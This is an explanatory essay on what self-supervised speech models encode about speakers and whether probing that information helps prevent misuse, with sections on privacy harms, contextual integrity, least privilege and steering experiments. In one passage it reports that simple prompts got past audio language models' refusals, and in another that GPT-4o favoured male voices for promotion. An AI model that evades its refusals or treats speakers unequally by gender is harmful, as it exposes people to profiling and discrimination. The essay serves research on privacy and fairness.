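# Does exposing the speaker information inside speech models help prevent its misuse?

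## What speech models encode about the person speaking

A speech model is a neural network that takes in recorded speech, produces speech, or does both. Such models transcribe meetings and medical dictation, check the identity of people who phone their bank, read text aloud and hold spoken conversations. Recorded speech carries information about the speaker's identity and, roughly, their age, sex, regional origin and sometimes state of health. Much of this *speaker information* remains in the numbers that a model computes from the sound, even when developers want only a transcript. One proposal for limiting the misuse of speaker information is to measure what a model has picked up about its speakers, so that developers can choose designs and training methods that pick up less.

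### What a voice carries

The vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx, vibrate at a rate that sets the pitch of a voice. The throat and mouth above them strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, which listeners hear mostly as timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. Anatomy determines much of a voice's pitch and timbre. Men's voices average about 120 hertz and women's about 200, according to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, and men's vocal tracts are about three centimetres longer. Habit also affects how a voice sounds. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2026) cites evidence that boys and girls may sound different partly because of how they articulate, and that transgender women can raise their pitch and adjust their resonance despite anatomical limits. Rhythm, pronunciation and word choice depend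 even more on upbringing and surroundings. A non-native speaker may pause where a native speaker would not, and speakers of two dialects may use different sounds for the same spelling.

*Speaker identity* means which individual is talking. A *speaker attribute* is a trait that many people share, such as gender, age, accent or a health condition. Wu and Cai describe how people often recognise someone they know by voice alone, and can judge a stranger's sex, age, region of origin and socio-economic status from their voice. The distinction matters because a company can work out that a caller is elderly without knowing her name, and a system that conceals names may still sort callers by accent.

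Some cues narrow down a speaker's identity far more than others. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Vali and colleagues, 2025) ranked the speakers in a database by their similarity to a test recording and measured the information gained in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. On average, pitch gave 1.0 bit, pronunciation 2.5 and style of wording 0.7. A *speaker embedding*, a single vector from a network trained to tell speakers apart, gave 10.0 bits, close to the 10.3 needed to single out one person among the 1,251 in its database. It ranked the right person first 97% of the time. The comparison is rough because the other three figures come from a different collection, with 11,696 speakers. Any one of these cues could also identify a minority of speakers perfectly, which the averages don't show.

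### From sound wave to vectors

Most research on speaker information concerns *self-supervised speech models*, which developers first train on large amounts of unlabelled audio and then adapt to particular tasks. An early one that is still widely used is wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues built at Facebook (*wav2vec 2.0*, 2020). Suppose someone takes three seconds to ask a smart speaker to turn on the kitchen light. The model receives the request as 48,000 numbers, with 16,000 measurements of air pressure for each second.

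Seven layers of sliding filters cut this signal into short overlapping windows, or frames. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds and starts about 20 milliseconds after the last, so the request yields roughly 150 frames. The filters turn each frame into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a Transformer, the type of network also used in text models. Each of its layers computes a new vector for every frame, and that vector can draw on the whole utterance. These new vectors are the model's *representations*. The smaller version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. In the larger version, a three-second request produces about 3.7 million numbers across the layers, none of which is labeled with its meaning.

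The first stage of training, pretraining, needs no transcripts. Baevski and colleagues used up to 53,000 hours of audiobook recordings. They hid about half of the frames, in stretches averaging 0.3 seconds, and trained the network to pick the true content of each hidden frame from a set that also included 100 decoys. All the decoys came from the same utterance, so the network could not identify the right answer from the speaker's voice alone. The task doesn't require recognizing speakers, but the trained network still encodes information about the voice. This information plausibly helps it fill the gaps, because the same vowel sounds different in a deep voice and a high one.

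In the second stage, *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further for one task. For transcription, Baevski and colleagues added a single output layer that maps each frame's vector to letters, and continued training on speech with transcripts. Transcription accuracy is usually measured by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, the model's word error rate on clean recordings was 4.8%, and with 960 hours it was 1.8%. Because fine-tuning can work with so little transcribed speech, many products can start from a few pretrained models, and what those models contain matters beyond the laboratory that trained them. Developers can also leave the pretrained model unchanged and feed its vectors to a separate, smaller system.

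A general-purpose speech model has to serve tasks with conflicting requirements. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* that transcription calls for the words without information about the speaker, while speaker recognition calls for the opposite.

Four kinds of system are relevant here. Transcription systems turn speech into text. Speaker recognition systems identify which known person is talking or check whether a caller is who she claims to be. Speech generators read text aloud or convert one voice into another, and some can clone a particular person's voice. Audio language models take in sound directly and answer questions about it or converse. A *cascaded pipeline* instead transcribes the speech first and passes only the text to a language model. The same component can serve very different purposes. *Overview of Speaker Modeling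 and Its Applications* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists biometric login, surveillance, forensics and voice cloning among the uses of speaker embeddings, along with anonymization, which alters a recording to make the speaker harder to identify while keeping the words.

### How a probe works

To find out whether those millions of unlabelled numbers contain information about a given property, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's representations as input. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test, among other things, whether a model's vectors reveal that someone is a non-native speaker of English.

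Researchers first freeze the model so that later steps can't change it. They run recordings through it and, at each layer, average the vectors over all frames. Averaging largely cancels out the individual speech sounds, which change from moment to moment, and leaves what stays constant through the utterance, including the voice. They then train a small classifier on these averages to separate native from non-native speakers, using recordings whose speakers have stated which they are. Finally, they test the classifier on speakers whose recordings were not used to train it.

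Probes for group traits, such as whether someone is a native speaker, need to be tested on people who were not in the training data. Herron and colleagues' first probes did very well on the training speakers but far worse on new ones, because the probes had memorised which of the training speakers were non-native. To address this, the researchers reduced each averaged vector to five numbers and penalised the probe whenever those numbers could be used to identify the speaker. Speaker-identity probes must instead be trained and tested on the same people, because their task is to recognise a fixed set of speakers in new recordings. High accuracy at recognising individuals therefore does not guarantee that a probe can recognise groups.

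A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with guessing. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed 11 models and predicted emotion from them with 89 to 96% accuracy at the best layer. But at least 84% of the recordings in their collection are labeled "neutral", so a probe that always predicted "neutral" would come close to that range on a test set with the same mix.

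Herron and colleagues use a stricter measure, *macro-F1*. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The probe that always predicts "neutral" scores 0.91 on that class and zero on the seven other emotions, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.11. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024), random guessing scores at most one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.125 for eight.

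By this measure, speaker information is widespread in speech models, though unevenly so. Herron and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a later model of the same type, on short smart-speaker commands. They could predict most attributes better than chance, and gender almost perfectly. Ethnicity was barely detectable in some models and undetectable in others, and socio-economic background was not consistently detectable in any. Identity was the easiest to predict after gender, with almost perfect scores on more than 1,000 speakers. Chiu and colleagues found similar results with a different set of 1,327 speakers. Using the best layer of each model, they correctly identified the speaker in 76 to 100% of 200 test recordings, whereas random guessing would be right less than once in a thousand tries.

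The amount of speaker information also varies across a model's layers. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) reports that in wav2vec 2.0 models, speaker information peaks in the early layers and information about speech sounds peaks in the middle ones, and that the two lie in largely separate directions of the vector space. Chiu and colleagues found the same early peak for speaker identity in most of their models, but in some of the large ones identity information rose again in the last layers, where earlier work had led researchers to expect almost only linguistic content.

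When a probe beats guessing on new material, the property is *decodable*. Whether the model itself makes any use of it is another matter.

### The harms and the people involved

The most direct harm is identification without consent, and courts are already hearing cases about it. In August 2026, a proposed class action in Illinois alleged that Walmart had made voiceprints from customers' calls without the consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires (Kimery, 2026, *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*). Meta faces similar claims, which a federal judge in California has declined to dismiss. The parties still dispute whether Meta obtained the plaintiff's recordings in a way capable of identifying her (Law360, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*).

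Someone can profile a speaker without knowing their name by using *attribute inference*, which means working out a speaker's traits without being told them. *Emotionless* (2019), a paper on voice assistants, warns that providers could infer stress, smoking habits or signs of Parkinson's disease from spoken commands. It cites an Amazon patent on reading emotion from the voice to target content, though the patent does not show that Amazon ever did this. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019) argues that speech data probably counts as sensitive data under European law.

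People may also be treated differently because of how they sound. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites automated English tests in which a candidate's first language affects the score, and therefore the chance of a university place or a scholarship. Withholding the candidate's background from the software does not solve this, because accent and intonation often reveal it.

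Speech models also transcribe some groups of speakers less accurately than others, which is a separate harm that can occur even when nobody is trying to learn about the speaker. Lin and colleagues report markedly higher word error rates for speakers of African American English, and trace part of the problem to training recordings that favour prestigious varieties of a language. Accented speech also produces more errors in medical dictation, where the mistakes can include wrong drug names and doses.

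Voice cloning uses speaker information to generate speech that sounds like a particular person. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, includes impersonation and identity theft. Professional voice actors also lose work when companies train a clone on their recordings without permission and use it in their place.

Four groups have a stake in the speaker information that speech models encode. Developers design and train the models. Deployers run them on people's voices, in a call centre or a clinic for example, and often have no part in designing them. Regulators set the rules on consent and use, and courts apply them. The people recorded bear most of the harm and usually have the least say. People who have never dealt with the system can also be affected. Bäckström and colleagues note that learning something about one speaker makes it more likely to be true of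 others with similar voices.

The *deployment context* lies between these groups. It covers who runs a system, on whose voices, for what purpose, and under what consent and rules. A voiceprint that gives a customer access to her bank account could also let someone else identify her in a recording of a crowd.

### The argument in six steps

The case for exposing speaker information has several steps, each of which depends on the one before it, and it can work for one harm but not another.

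1. Inspection shows what a model encodes. Probes and similar tools give developers a reliable picture of the speaker information in its representations.
2. What the model encodes bears on harm. The information found plays some part in identification, profiling, unequal treatment, transcription errors or cloning.
3. Design choices change what the model encodes. A different architecture, training objective or fine-tuning method leaves less of the harmful information in place.
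4. The change holds against someone trying to recover the information, including an attacker who knows which protection the developers applied.
5. Those who could act on the finding do so. Developers change their models, deployers choose the safer ones, or regulators require it.
6. Harm to the people recorded falls.

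## Three views on whether exposing speaker information reduces harm

Researchers disagree about which of these six steps is weakest. Some think that once inspection shows what a model encodes, developers can change the design to prevent the harm, and that the later steps are mostly engineering. Others doubt step 2 because they think most of the harm depends on the setting in which a system runs, whatever its vectors contain. Still others worry about step 5, because people who want to profile speakers can act on a finding as easily as developers can. Some ethics statements combine two of these positions.

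### Designing the harm out

Developers need to know what speaker information a model holds before they can limit it. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to systems that listen and talk at the same time. These systems compute new vectors continuously while the user speaks. If the vectors carry speaker identity, anyone who obtains them can recognise the user whatever she talks about, even if a filter removes names and addresses from the conversation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) criticise ordinary probes and propose a different kind, but they write that ordinary probes "can be indispensable" for finding out whether a model stores sensitive information such as speaker identity.

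Finding speaker information may also help remove it. Recordings that scientists collect to study mental and physical health can also identify the volunteers. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) argues that understanding better which parts of a voice carry identity would improve anonymization. Researchers could suppress those parts, keep the words and expression, and share the recordings at much lower risk.

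A second argument is that tests of a system's outputs miss information that the system holds but does not use. Most studies of gender in transcription compare error rates for men and women. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, call this a "litmus test" for bias and say that understanding how models encode and use gender takes more analysis. Figures from Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, support this. On recordings from the public Common Voice collection, the word error rates of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between men and women. Yet a probe predicted gender from Whisper's vectors with a macro-F1 of 0.94, the highest of the three models tested. For wav2vec 2.0, the error gap was 3.5 points and the probe score was slightly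 lower, at 0.92. An auditor who saw only the transcripts would have ranked Whisper safest, without learning that a stored copy of its vectors could reveal a speaker's gender.

The third argument is that many products can start from one encoder, so if its developers removed a piece of speaker information, every product would inherit the protection, including those whose makers never think about privacy. This depends on the protection surviving later training. Herron and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to identify speakers often made gender and age easier to decode, so a customer who fine-tunes the encoder for that purpose might well undo the protection.

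People who hold this view do not all want the same design. Krishnan and colleagues hope for gender-neutral and eventually "speaker-blind" vectors, after an experiment in which transcription still worked, with some loss of accuracy, when gender information was removed. Herron and colleagues hope for fairer transcription, and their recommendations include experiments with extra classifiers that amplify some kinds of speaker-group information in some layers, since earlier work had found that making a middle layer retain speaker information can improve transcription. They offer no finished algorithm, and say that researchers still need to establish how much of this information a model needs to perform well. Designing the harm out may therefore mean reducing speaker information to prevent identification but increasing it to prevent bad transcripts.

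Researchers who build such designs make limited claims about them. *SITA* (2026) describes a training method that makes representations less dependent on the speaker, for tonal languages with little recorded speech. Its ethics statement says that the method does not guarantee the removal of all demographic information or prevent later misuse. *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning* (2026) aims to capture the rhythm and melody of speech while protecting speakers' privacy. The researchers assumed that an attacker has fairly little speech from each person, and they acknowledge that an attacker with more might be able to recognize speakers.

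Bourrel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can read an attribute, that an intervention can change what the probe reads, and that the system then treats people better. To test whether each leads to the next, they averaged a model's vectors for a group with many transcription errors and for a group with few, and took the difference between the averages. They scaled this difference and added it to the vectors of speakers in the first group as the model transcribed their speech. In other runs, they took the direction from a probe instead.

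The best result was for native Spanish speakers reading English, for whom one model's error rate fell from 11.96% to 11.27%. That closed less than a tenth of the gap with native English speakers, and the result came from 36 recordings. In another run, the share of men's recordings that a probe classified as female rose from 8% to nearly 100%, while the transcripts got slightly worse. The method also requires knowing each speaker's group in advance, so a company that used it to make transcription fairer would first have to profile its users.

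### Judging the setting

Some developers of speech technology have always treated harm as a problem of how people use their work. *SpeechBrain* (2021) introduced an open toolkit for building many kinds of speech systems. Its statement on social impact lists help for people with hearing loss and the detection of speech disorders among the benefits, but says that the developers "cannot have full control over the actual use" of what they release. It relies on laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to protect privacy. *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages* (2024), which presents an encoder called XEUS, notes that such a model has limited uses until someone fine-tunes it, and attributes bias and misuse to the resulting systems. *ChildVox* (2026) presents tests and models for children's speech. Its developers planned to control use directly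 by releasing most of the models under a licence that forbids surveillance, clinical and commercial use.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory for this position in 2004, which she called *contextual integrity*. She describes any flow of personal information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A flow respects privacy when these features fit the norms of the setting. A patient who tells her doctor about a tremor expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but the doctor would violate her privacy by telling the patient's employer. Existing norms don't settle every case, because a new practice may be better than the old one. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whose interests the new flow serves and whether it supports the purposes of the setting, such as healing or teaching.

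On this account, the distinction between public and private recordings is too crude. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses recordings of city council meetings, where people address a public body on the record and know that the city will post the video. The researchers classify each voice only as an official or a member of the public, and say that nobody should use their tool to infer race, gender or age. *SPARC* (2026) uses public podcasts to study what transcripts reveal about speakers. Its ethics statement notes that appearing on a podcast does not mean a person expects software to link her recordings or infer her demographic traits. Anyone can play the recordings used in both projects, but counting how often residents speak at a meeting fits the purpose of the meeting, while estimating their ages would not.

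In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues gave a related warning to computer scientists who work on fairness. They named five *abstraction traps*, mistakes that come from treating a technical component apart from the society around it. The framing trap is to study a model and leave out the people who act on its results. For example, an encoder may have equal error rates while supervisors discipline only some of the workers it flags. The portability trap is to assume that a system suited to one setting will suit another, as when a hospital adopts a captioning model tested on lectures. The formalism trap is to reduce a contested idea such as fairness to a formula, and a macro-F1 score for gender can be misused in this way. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change once the technology arrives. Call-centre staff who know that software scores their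 voices may start to perform for it. The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must be technical, when it may be not to use the system at all.

*Voice or Stereotype?* (2026), a study of gender in speech-to-speech conversation systems, gives the warning some support. When what a speaker said went against a gender stereotype, a model inferred gender from the topic instead of the voice, and it misgendered most such speakers in all three languages tested. Removing gender from the acoustic representation would not prevent this error, because the error came from the topic. The study suggests testing several remedies, including suppressing gender inferences that nobody asked for, letting the system express uncertainty, and giving the voice *more* weight against the stereotype.

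The most practical version of this view comes from computer security. Under the *principle of least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its task. A PDF reader, for example, should not have access to the microphone. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to audio language models. It examines whether the language model needs the speaker's audio at all and, if so, which features of the sound it needs. An assistant that carries out spoken commands often needs only the transcript from a cascaded pipeline. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound, because a transcript would hide the learner's mistakes, but it doesn't need to know who the learner is.

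He and colleagues suspect that many systems pass on the sound out of habit. Developers of image models fed images directly into the language model because written descriptions lost too much detail. Developers of speech models then did the same with audio, although a transcript preserves much of what people want from speech. Apart from faster responses, He and colleagues found little systematic evidence of how much direct audio improves practical applications.

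He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, answer two objections. The first is that it would be simpler to train a single model to refuse improper requests. They reply that simple prompts got past such refusals in their tests, whereas a language model that receives only text has no voice to analyse. The second is that images also reveal identity, so audio deserves no special treatment. They reply that there are better ways to remove sensitive information from audio, and that people who talk to machines all day have no protection comparable to switching off a camera.

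A weakness of this view is that it relies heavily on deployers, some of whom misuse the models themselves. A licence that forbids surveillance restrains companies that read licences and fear lawsuits, but others may ignore it. The original developer may be unable to help because, as He and colleagues note, when another company has built a model into its product, the model's provider often cannot tell whether a request comes from a workplace, a school or somewhere else.

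### Tools that serve both sides

A probe that reveals whether a speech encoder carries information about an attribute can also be used to infer that attribute. For example, a developer can show that an encoder carries age information by using a probe to estimate the ages of speakers who weren't in its training data. Anyone who copies the probe and the encoder can run them on any recording, without understanding how the encoder works. *SPARC* calls the capabilities it evaluates "inherently dual use" and discourages their use by police, employers and others who make high-stakes decisions.

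Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, faced this problem when they decided what to release. Neural audio codecs are networks that compress sound into short codes, and many speech language models work with these codes. The codecs they studied have several codebooks, often arranged so that the first gives a rough version of the sound and each later one encodes part of what the earlier ones missed. Lee and colleagues rebuilt recordings from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on, and ran trait classifiers on every version. They measured how far each classifier's answers agreed with its answers on the original recording, using a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

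κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lee and colleagues define a trait's depth as the point in the stack of codebooks where kappa first reaches 90% of its value for the whole stack. Averaged over 17 codecs, the speaker's sex was the shallowest trait, followed by accent and emotion, then age group and voice quality. A developer could use these profiles to decide which codebooks to regenerate when anonymizing a voice, but someone else could use them to alter a trait in a recording of another person. The researchers mention both uses, and for that reason published their measurements without tools for editing traits.

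The same tension appears with written language. *iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) presents a text model that represents each word as a mixture of eight "sense" vectors. Users can see which vector goes with a trait such as sarcasm or frequent pronouns, and can delete it. Anand and colleagues believe this openness supports accountability, but they warn that representations which expose writers' traits could also help people profile or identify them, especially without their consent. Speech also carries traits that people cannot easily edit out.

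The stakes are higher for some groups. *Just Because We Camp, Doesn't Mean We Should* (2024) considers whether researchers should model queer voices at all. A disabled person who speaks through a synthetic voice may lose an important part of their identity if no available voice sounds like them, and systems trained on too narrow a range of voices may misgender people. These are reasons to build the models, but the paper urges extreme caution because of the potential for harm. Making a synthetic voice sound gay requires knowing what listeners hear as gay, and someone could also use that knowledge to pick out real people who sound gay.

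Such sorting can do damage even when it is inaccurate. *HuPER* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing individual speech sounds, lists unreliable conclusions about speakers or groups among the system's possible misuses. *Vox-Profile* (2025), a published set of trait classifiers, gets about three in ten speakers wrong when sorting them into three age groups, according to figures cited in *SPARC*. Its makers rule out using it to profile individuals. An insurer that did so anyway would misjudge many customers, who might never learn why their premiums had changed.

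One reply to this worry is that systems already on the market infer gender whenever they choose a pronoun or a persona for a user. *Voice or Stereotype?* defends its measurements on that ground, saying that it audits gender recognition without endorsing it. Keeping the measurements secret would leave those systems running and deprive their critics of evidence. This reply is convincing for a finding such as "this model misgenders people", but less convincing for a ready-made classifier, which gives its users a new ability as well as information.

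### One encoder in four settings

Suppose a company licenses one encoder to four customers, who use it for different purposes. Nobody fine-tunes it, so its vectors are the same for every customer, and a probe can predict gender from them with a macro-F1 of 0.94.

| Setting | Who receives the result | The speaker's position | Use for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live captioning | The person reading the captions | Often a colleague or passer-by who never chose the system | None; the reader wants the words |
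| Bank verification | The bank | A customer who agreed and can use a password instead | None by itself; the voice as a whole identifies her |
| Monitoring of call-centre staff | The employer | A worker who risks her job by refusing | None that would justify a different score |
| Clinical speech screening | A clinician | A patient who consented to the test | Comparison with the right normal range |

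A deaf employee uses live captions to follow a meeting. If the software runs on her phone, shows the text and deletes the vectors, nobody receives the gender information in them. The harm she is most likely to notice is a bad transcript of a colleague with an unfamiliar accent. But if the phone sends the vectors to a server and the provider keeps them, a company her colleagues have never dealt with holds information about their voices. Deleting the vectors is the sensible precaution, and it works for every attribute at once, including those nobody has thought to probe.

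The bank needs speaker identity to verify its customers, so it can't remove all speaker information. It could in principle do without gender, since Bourrel and colleagues cite a system that conceals attributes and can still verify speakers. But the bank probably has the customer's gender on file already, so concealing the vectors' gender information would protect her mainly if someone stole them. She has more to fear from the system accepting an impostor, the system locking her out because it works badly for voices like hers, or the bank reusing her voiceprint for a purpose she never agreed to.

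The employer in the call centre also knows the workers' genders, so disclosure is hardly the issue there. If the software scores "warmth" and the score depends partly on gender, a woman and a man who handle a call equally well may receive different scores and different pay. A study by He and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT-4o, which recommended promotion almost twice as often for male voices as for female voices speaking the same sentence. Removing gender from the vectors could make the scores fairer, but it would not give workers a way to refuse emotion monitoring or make that monitoring acceptable. EU law bans the practice at work, with narrow exceptions such as medical purposes.

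Removing gender information from speech models used in a clinic could harm patients. A pitch that is ordinary for a man can be unusually low for a woman, so a clinician looking for signs of disease needs to know the speaker's gender. The patient wants the system to extract health information from her voice, which is what the call-centre worker has most reason to fear. If the clinic passed the patient's result to an employer or an insurer, that use of the information would be improper, even though the encoder had not changed.

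The probe score of 0.94 is therefore a poor guide to harm across these settings, where the right response ranges from deleting the vectors to deliberately keeping gender in them. The example also suggests that one fix in a shared base model will not protect every product, because removing gender from the encoder might improve the call centre's product but make the clinic's worse.

### Why least privilege needs inspection

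Those who favour inspection can accept all of this and still reply that a deployer who wants to give each component only what it needs must first know what each component carries. The bank cannot decide whether to store the encoder's vectors until it knows whether they also reveal signs of illness. Deleting the vectors is safe when nobody needs them again, but many systems have to pass some information on.

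In some codecs, developers train the first codebook to imitate a self-supervised speech model so that it captures mainly linguistic content. *The Model Hears You* suggests that a language model could rely mostly on such layers when it follows spoken instructions, and use others only for tasks such as counting the people in a room. This would be a form of least privilege, but when Lee and colleagues compared codecs, they found that first codebooks trained in this way preserved, on average, more information about most speaker traits than first codebooks trained without it. The codecs also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the training method was responsible. Still, a deployer should test how much speaker information a layer contains rather than trust the label "semantic".

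Even a transcript, the simplest safeguard, needs checking. It removes pitch and timbre but keeps the speaker's choice of words, which is enough to identify a few people. *SPARC* is designed to measure this kind of exposure. If a hospital sends transcripts to an outside language model, they may be safer than recordings, but they are not anonymous.

He and colleagues accept that their principle depends on measurement. They complain that many developers of open audio language models do not test for these risks, while companies with closed models often test but keep the test suites private. They want both groups to publish their evaluations. Their argument for controlling deployment therefore also supports exposing speaker information, but more narrowly than the argument of researchers who hope for speaker-blind models, because the deployer needs to know what passes between components but may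 not need a full account of every layer.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies which harm it means. The first remaining dispute is over how to treat an ability to identify speakers that nobody uses. People who want to design the harm out see danger in any store of vectors that *could* identify someone, since thieves may steal it or a new owner may repurpose it. Under contextual integrity, nothing has gone wrong until information flows where it should not. Courts may not require such a flow. According to He and colleagues, a voiceprint claim against Meta went ahead because of what its technology was allegedly able to do.

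The views also depend on different assumptions about deployers. Safer defaults in a shared encoder help most with careless deployers, who tend not to change them. A deployer determined to profile people can retrain the encoder or buy another. Removing speaker information helps against such a deployer only if none of it remains, and rules have to be enforced to help.

People also disagree about who should decide whether to remove speaker information. An encoder's developer can protect millions of people by removing it once, but cannot foresee every use that needs it, such as a clinic's. Supporters of this approach have to explain what happens to those uses. Deployers know their own purposes, but some, such as a call centre, may have strong reasons to keep the information in. Those who would leave the choice to deployers have to explain who protects workers from their employer.

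Publication helps wrongdoers only as far as it adds to what they could already do. Reporting that wav2vec 2.0 encodes gender adds almost nothing, because researchers have published this finding repeatedly and anyone with labelled recordings can confirm it. Releasing a trained classifier adds more, because its users don't have to collect those recordings. Releasing an editing tool also adds more, because people can use it without understanding the model.

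## What a probe shows, and what it leaves open

Researchers who report that a speech model encodes gender may mean any of three things. Gender may be readable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's vectors. It may make up much of the representation, so that vectors differ largely according to whether a man or a woman spoke. Or the model may use it, so that changing the gender information would change the output. A transcription model's vectors could contain a tiny trace of gender that a probe can read but that never affects the transcript. Whether encoded information bears on harm, as step 2 of the argument requires, depends on which of these claims are true and on which harm is at stake.

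### How much of a representation concerns the speaker

An ordinary probe starts from a vector and predicts a label. Shen and colleagues reversed the direction. Their *encoding probe* starts from known features of a moment of speech and tries to reconstruct the vector that the model computed for it. It uses five sets of features: acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, the speech sound, the speaker's identity, the grammar of the sentence, and the word. A linear regression combines them to predict every number in the vector. The score is the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression fails to explain:

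unexplained variance = 1 − R² = squared prediction errors / total squared variation

The researchers then drop one set of features, fit the regression again and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose all five sets together leave 60% of the variance unexplained, and the figure rises to 63% without the speaker labels. The speaker labels then account for three percentage points that the other four sets cannot explain. Dropping the speech sounds instead gives a figure that can be compared with this one.

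Accuracy scores do not allow this comparison. In the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over classes so that rare ones count equally. The higher speaker score does not show that the model mostly represents voices. In the encoding probe, removing the acoustic measurements hurt the reconstruction more than removing the speaker did, at every layer, and removing the speech sounds also hurt it more.

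Both results can be true because a classifier can pick up a slight shift in the vectors if it is consistent for each speaker, even when the changes from one speech sound to the next are far larger. A small contribution from speaker identity therefore does not mean the privacy risk is small. Even in the middle layers, where speaker identity was hardest to read, the probe recognised about 46% of speakers from a single frame, compared with about 0.4% for always guessing the most frequent speaker. An attacker with a whole recording could average over many frames and would probably do better.

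Fine-tuning for transcription shrank the speaker's contribution and made speech sounds count for more in the upper layers. Shen and colleagues also tuned a version to identify speakers. From about the seventh of its twelve layers upward, leaving out the speaker labels raised the unexplained variance to close to 100%, while leaving out acoustics or speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet ordinary probes could still detect speech sounds in those layers, and speaker identity at the top of the transcription version. Another speaker-identification model, tuned on different recordings, looked much like the untuned one, so the task alone does not determine the result.

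Comparisons between versions of a model are more reliable here than comparisons between sets of features, because a set with more numbers can explain more variation just by being larger. When Shen and colleagues compressed their description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to 57% of its original value. The ranking of acoustics above speaker identity therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to describe each. The encoding probe also shows only what the vectors contain, and does not test how the model uses them.

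### Changing the vectors without fixing the transcripts

If a transcription model relied on a readable attribute, changing that attribute in its vectors should change the transcripts. Bourrel and colleagues tried this, without retraining, on Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT (another self-supervised speech model). They used up to 1,500 test recordings from Common Voice and 428 from the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same English passage. Before changing the vectors, they measured how readable each attribute was and how much error rates differed between groups. The ranges below cover the three models on Common Voice.

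| Attribute | Best probe score (macro-F1) | Score from guessing | Groups compared | Gap in word error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.50 | Men and women | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Accent | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.19 | India/South Asia and England | 3.2 to 16.4 |
| Age | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.20 | Teens and forties | 6.4 to 14.9 |

Gender was by far the easiest attribute for a probe to read, but it had the smallest gaps in error rate between groups. Age was the hardest to read and had some of the largest gaps. The researchers chose pairs of groups that differed in error rate, and recording conditions may account for part of the gaps, so the table does not rank the causes of error. Still, a developer who used probe scores to decide where to look for unfair transcripts would start with gender, where the gaps were smallest.

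They call this shift between groups *steering*. In its simplest form it needs two lines:

v = average vector of the lower-error group − average vector of the higher-error group

new vector = old vector + α × v / ‖v‖

Because v is divided by its length, ‖v‖, α alone sets the size of the push. Bourrel and colleagues searched through many combinations of model, group, layer and strength, then selected 22 to run again. Eighteen reduced errors for the group they targeted, but only nine had 95% confidence intervals entirely below zero, and no reduction reached 0.7 percentage points. The researchers chose many of these settings because they looked promising in the earlier search, so nine out of 22 probably overstates how well the method works.

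The changes inside the models were often very large. In the wav2vec 2.0 run that led a probe to classify almost all men's recordings as female, the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. Later layers reversed the change, and by the last one the share classified as female was about 40% with or without it. This reversal doesn't seem to explain why the error rate barely moved, because in Whisper a similar change lasted to the final layer, where the probe still classified 97% of men's recordings as female, and the error rate fell by only 0.24 points. The largest improvement, for Spanish speakers, came from a run in which the probe reclassified fewer than half the recordings as belonging to the target group.

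These models may still use gender. The push may have missed the directions that the models rely on, and adding the same vector to every frame only crudely imitates another voice. The final runs also included no systematic comparison with random pushes of the same size, so it is unclear whether the small gains had anything to do with the speaker's group.

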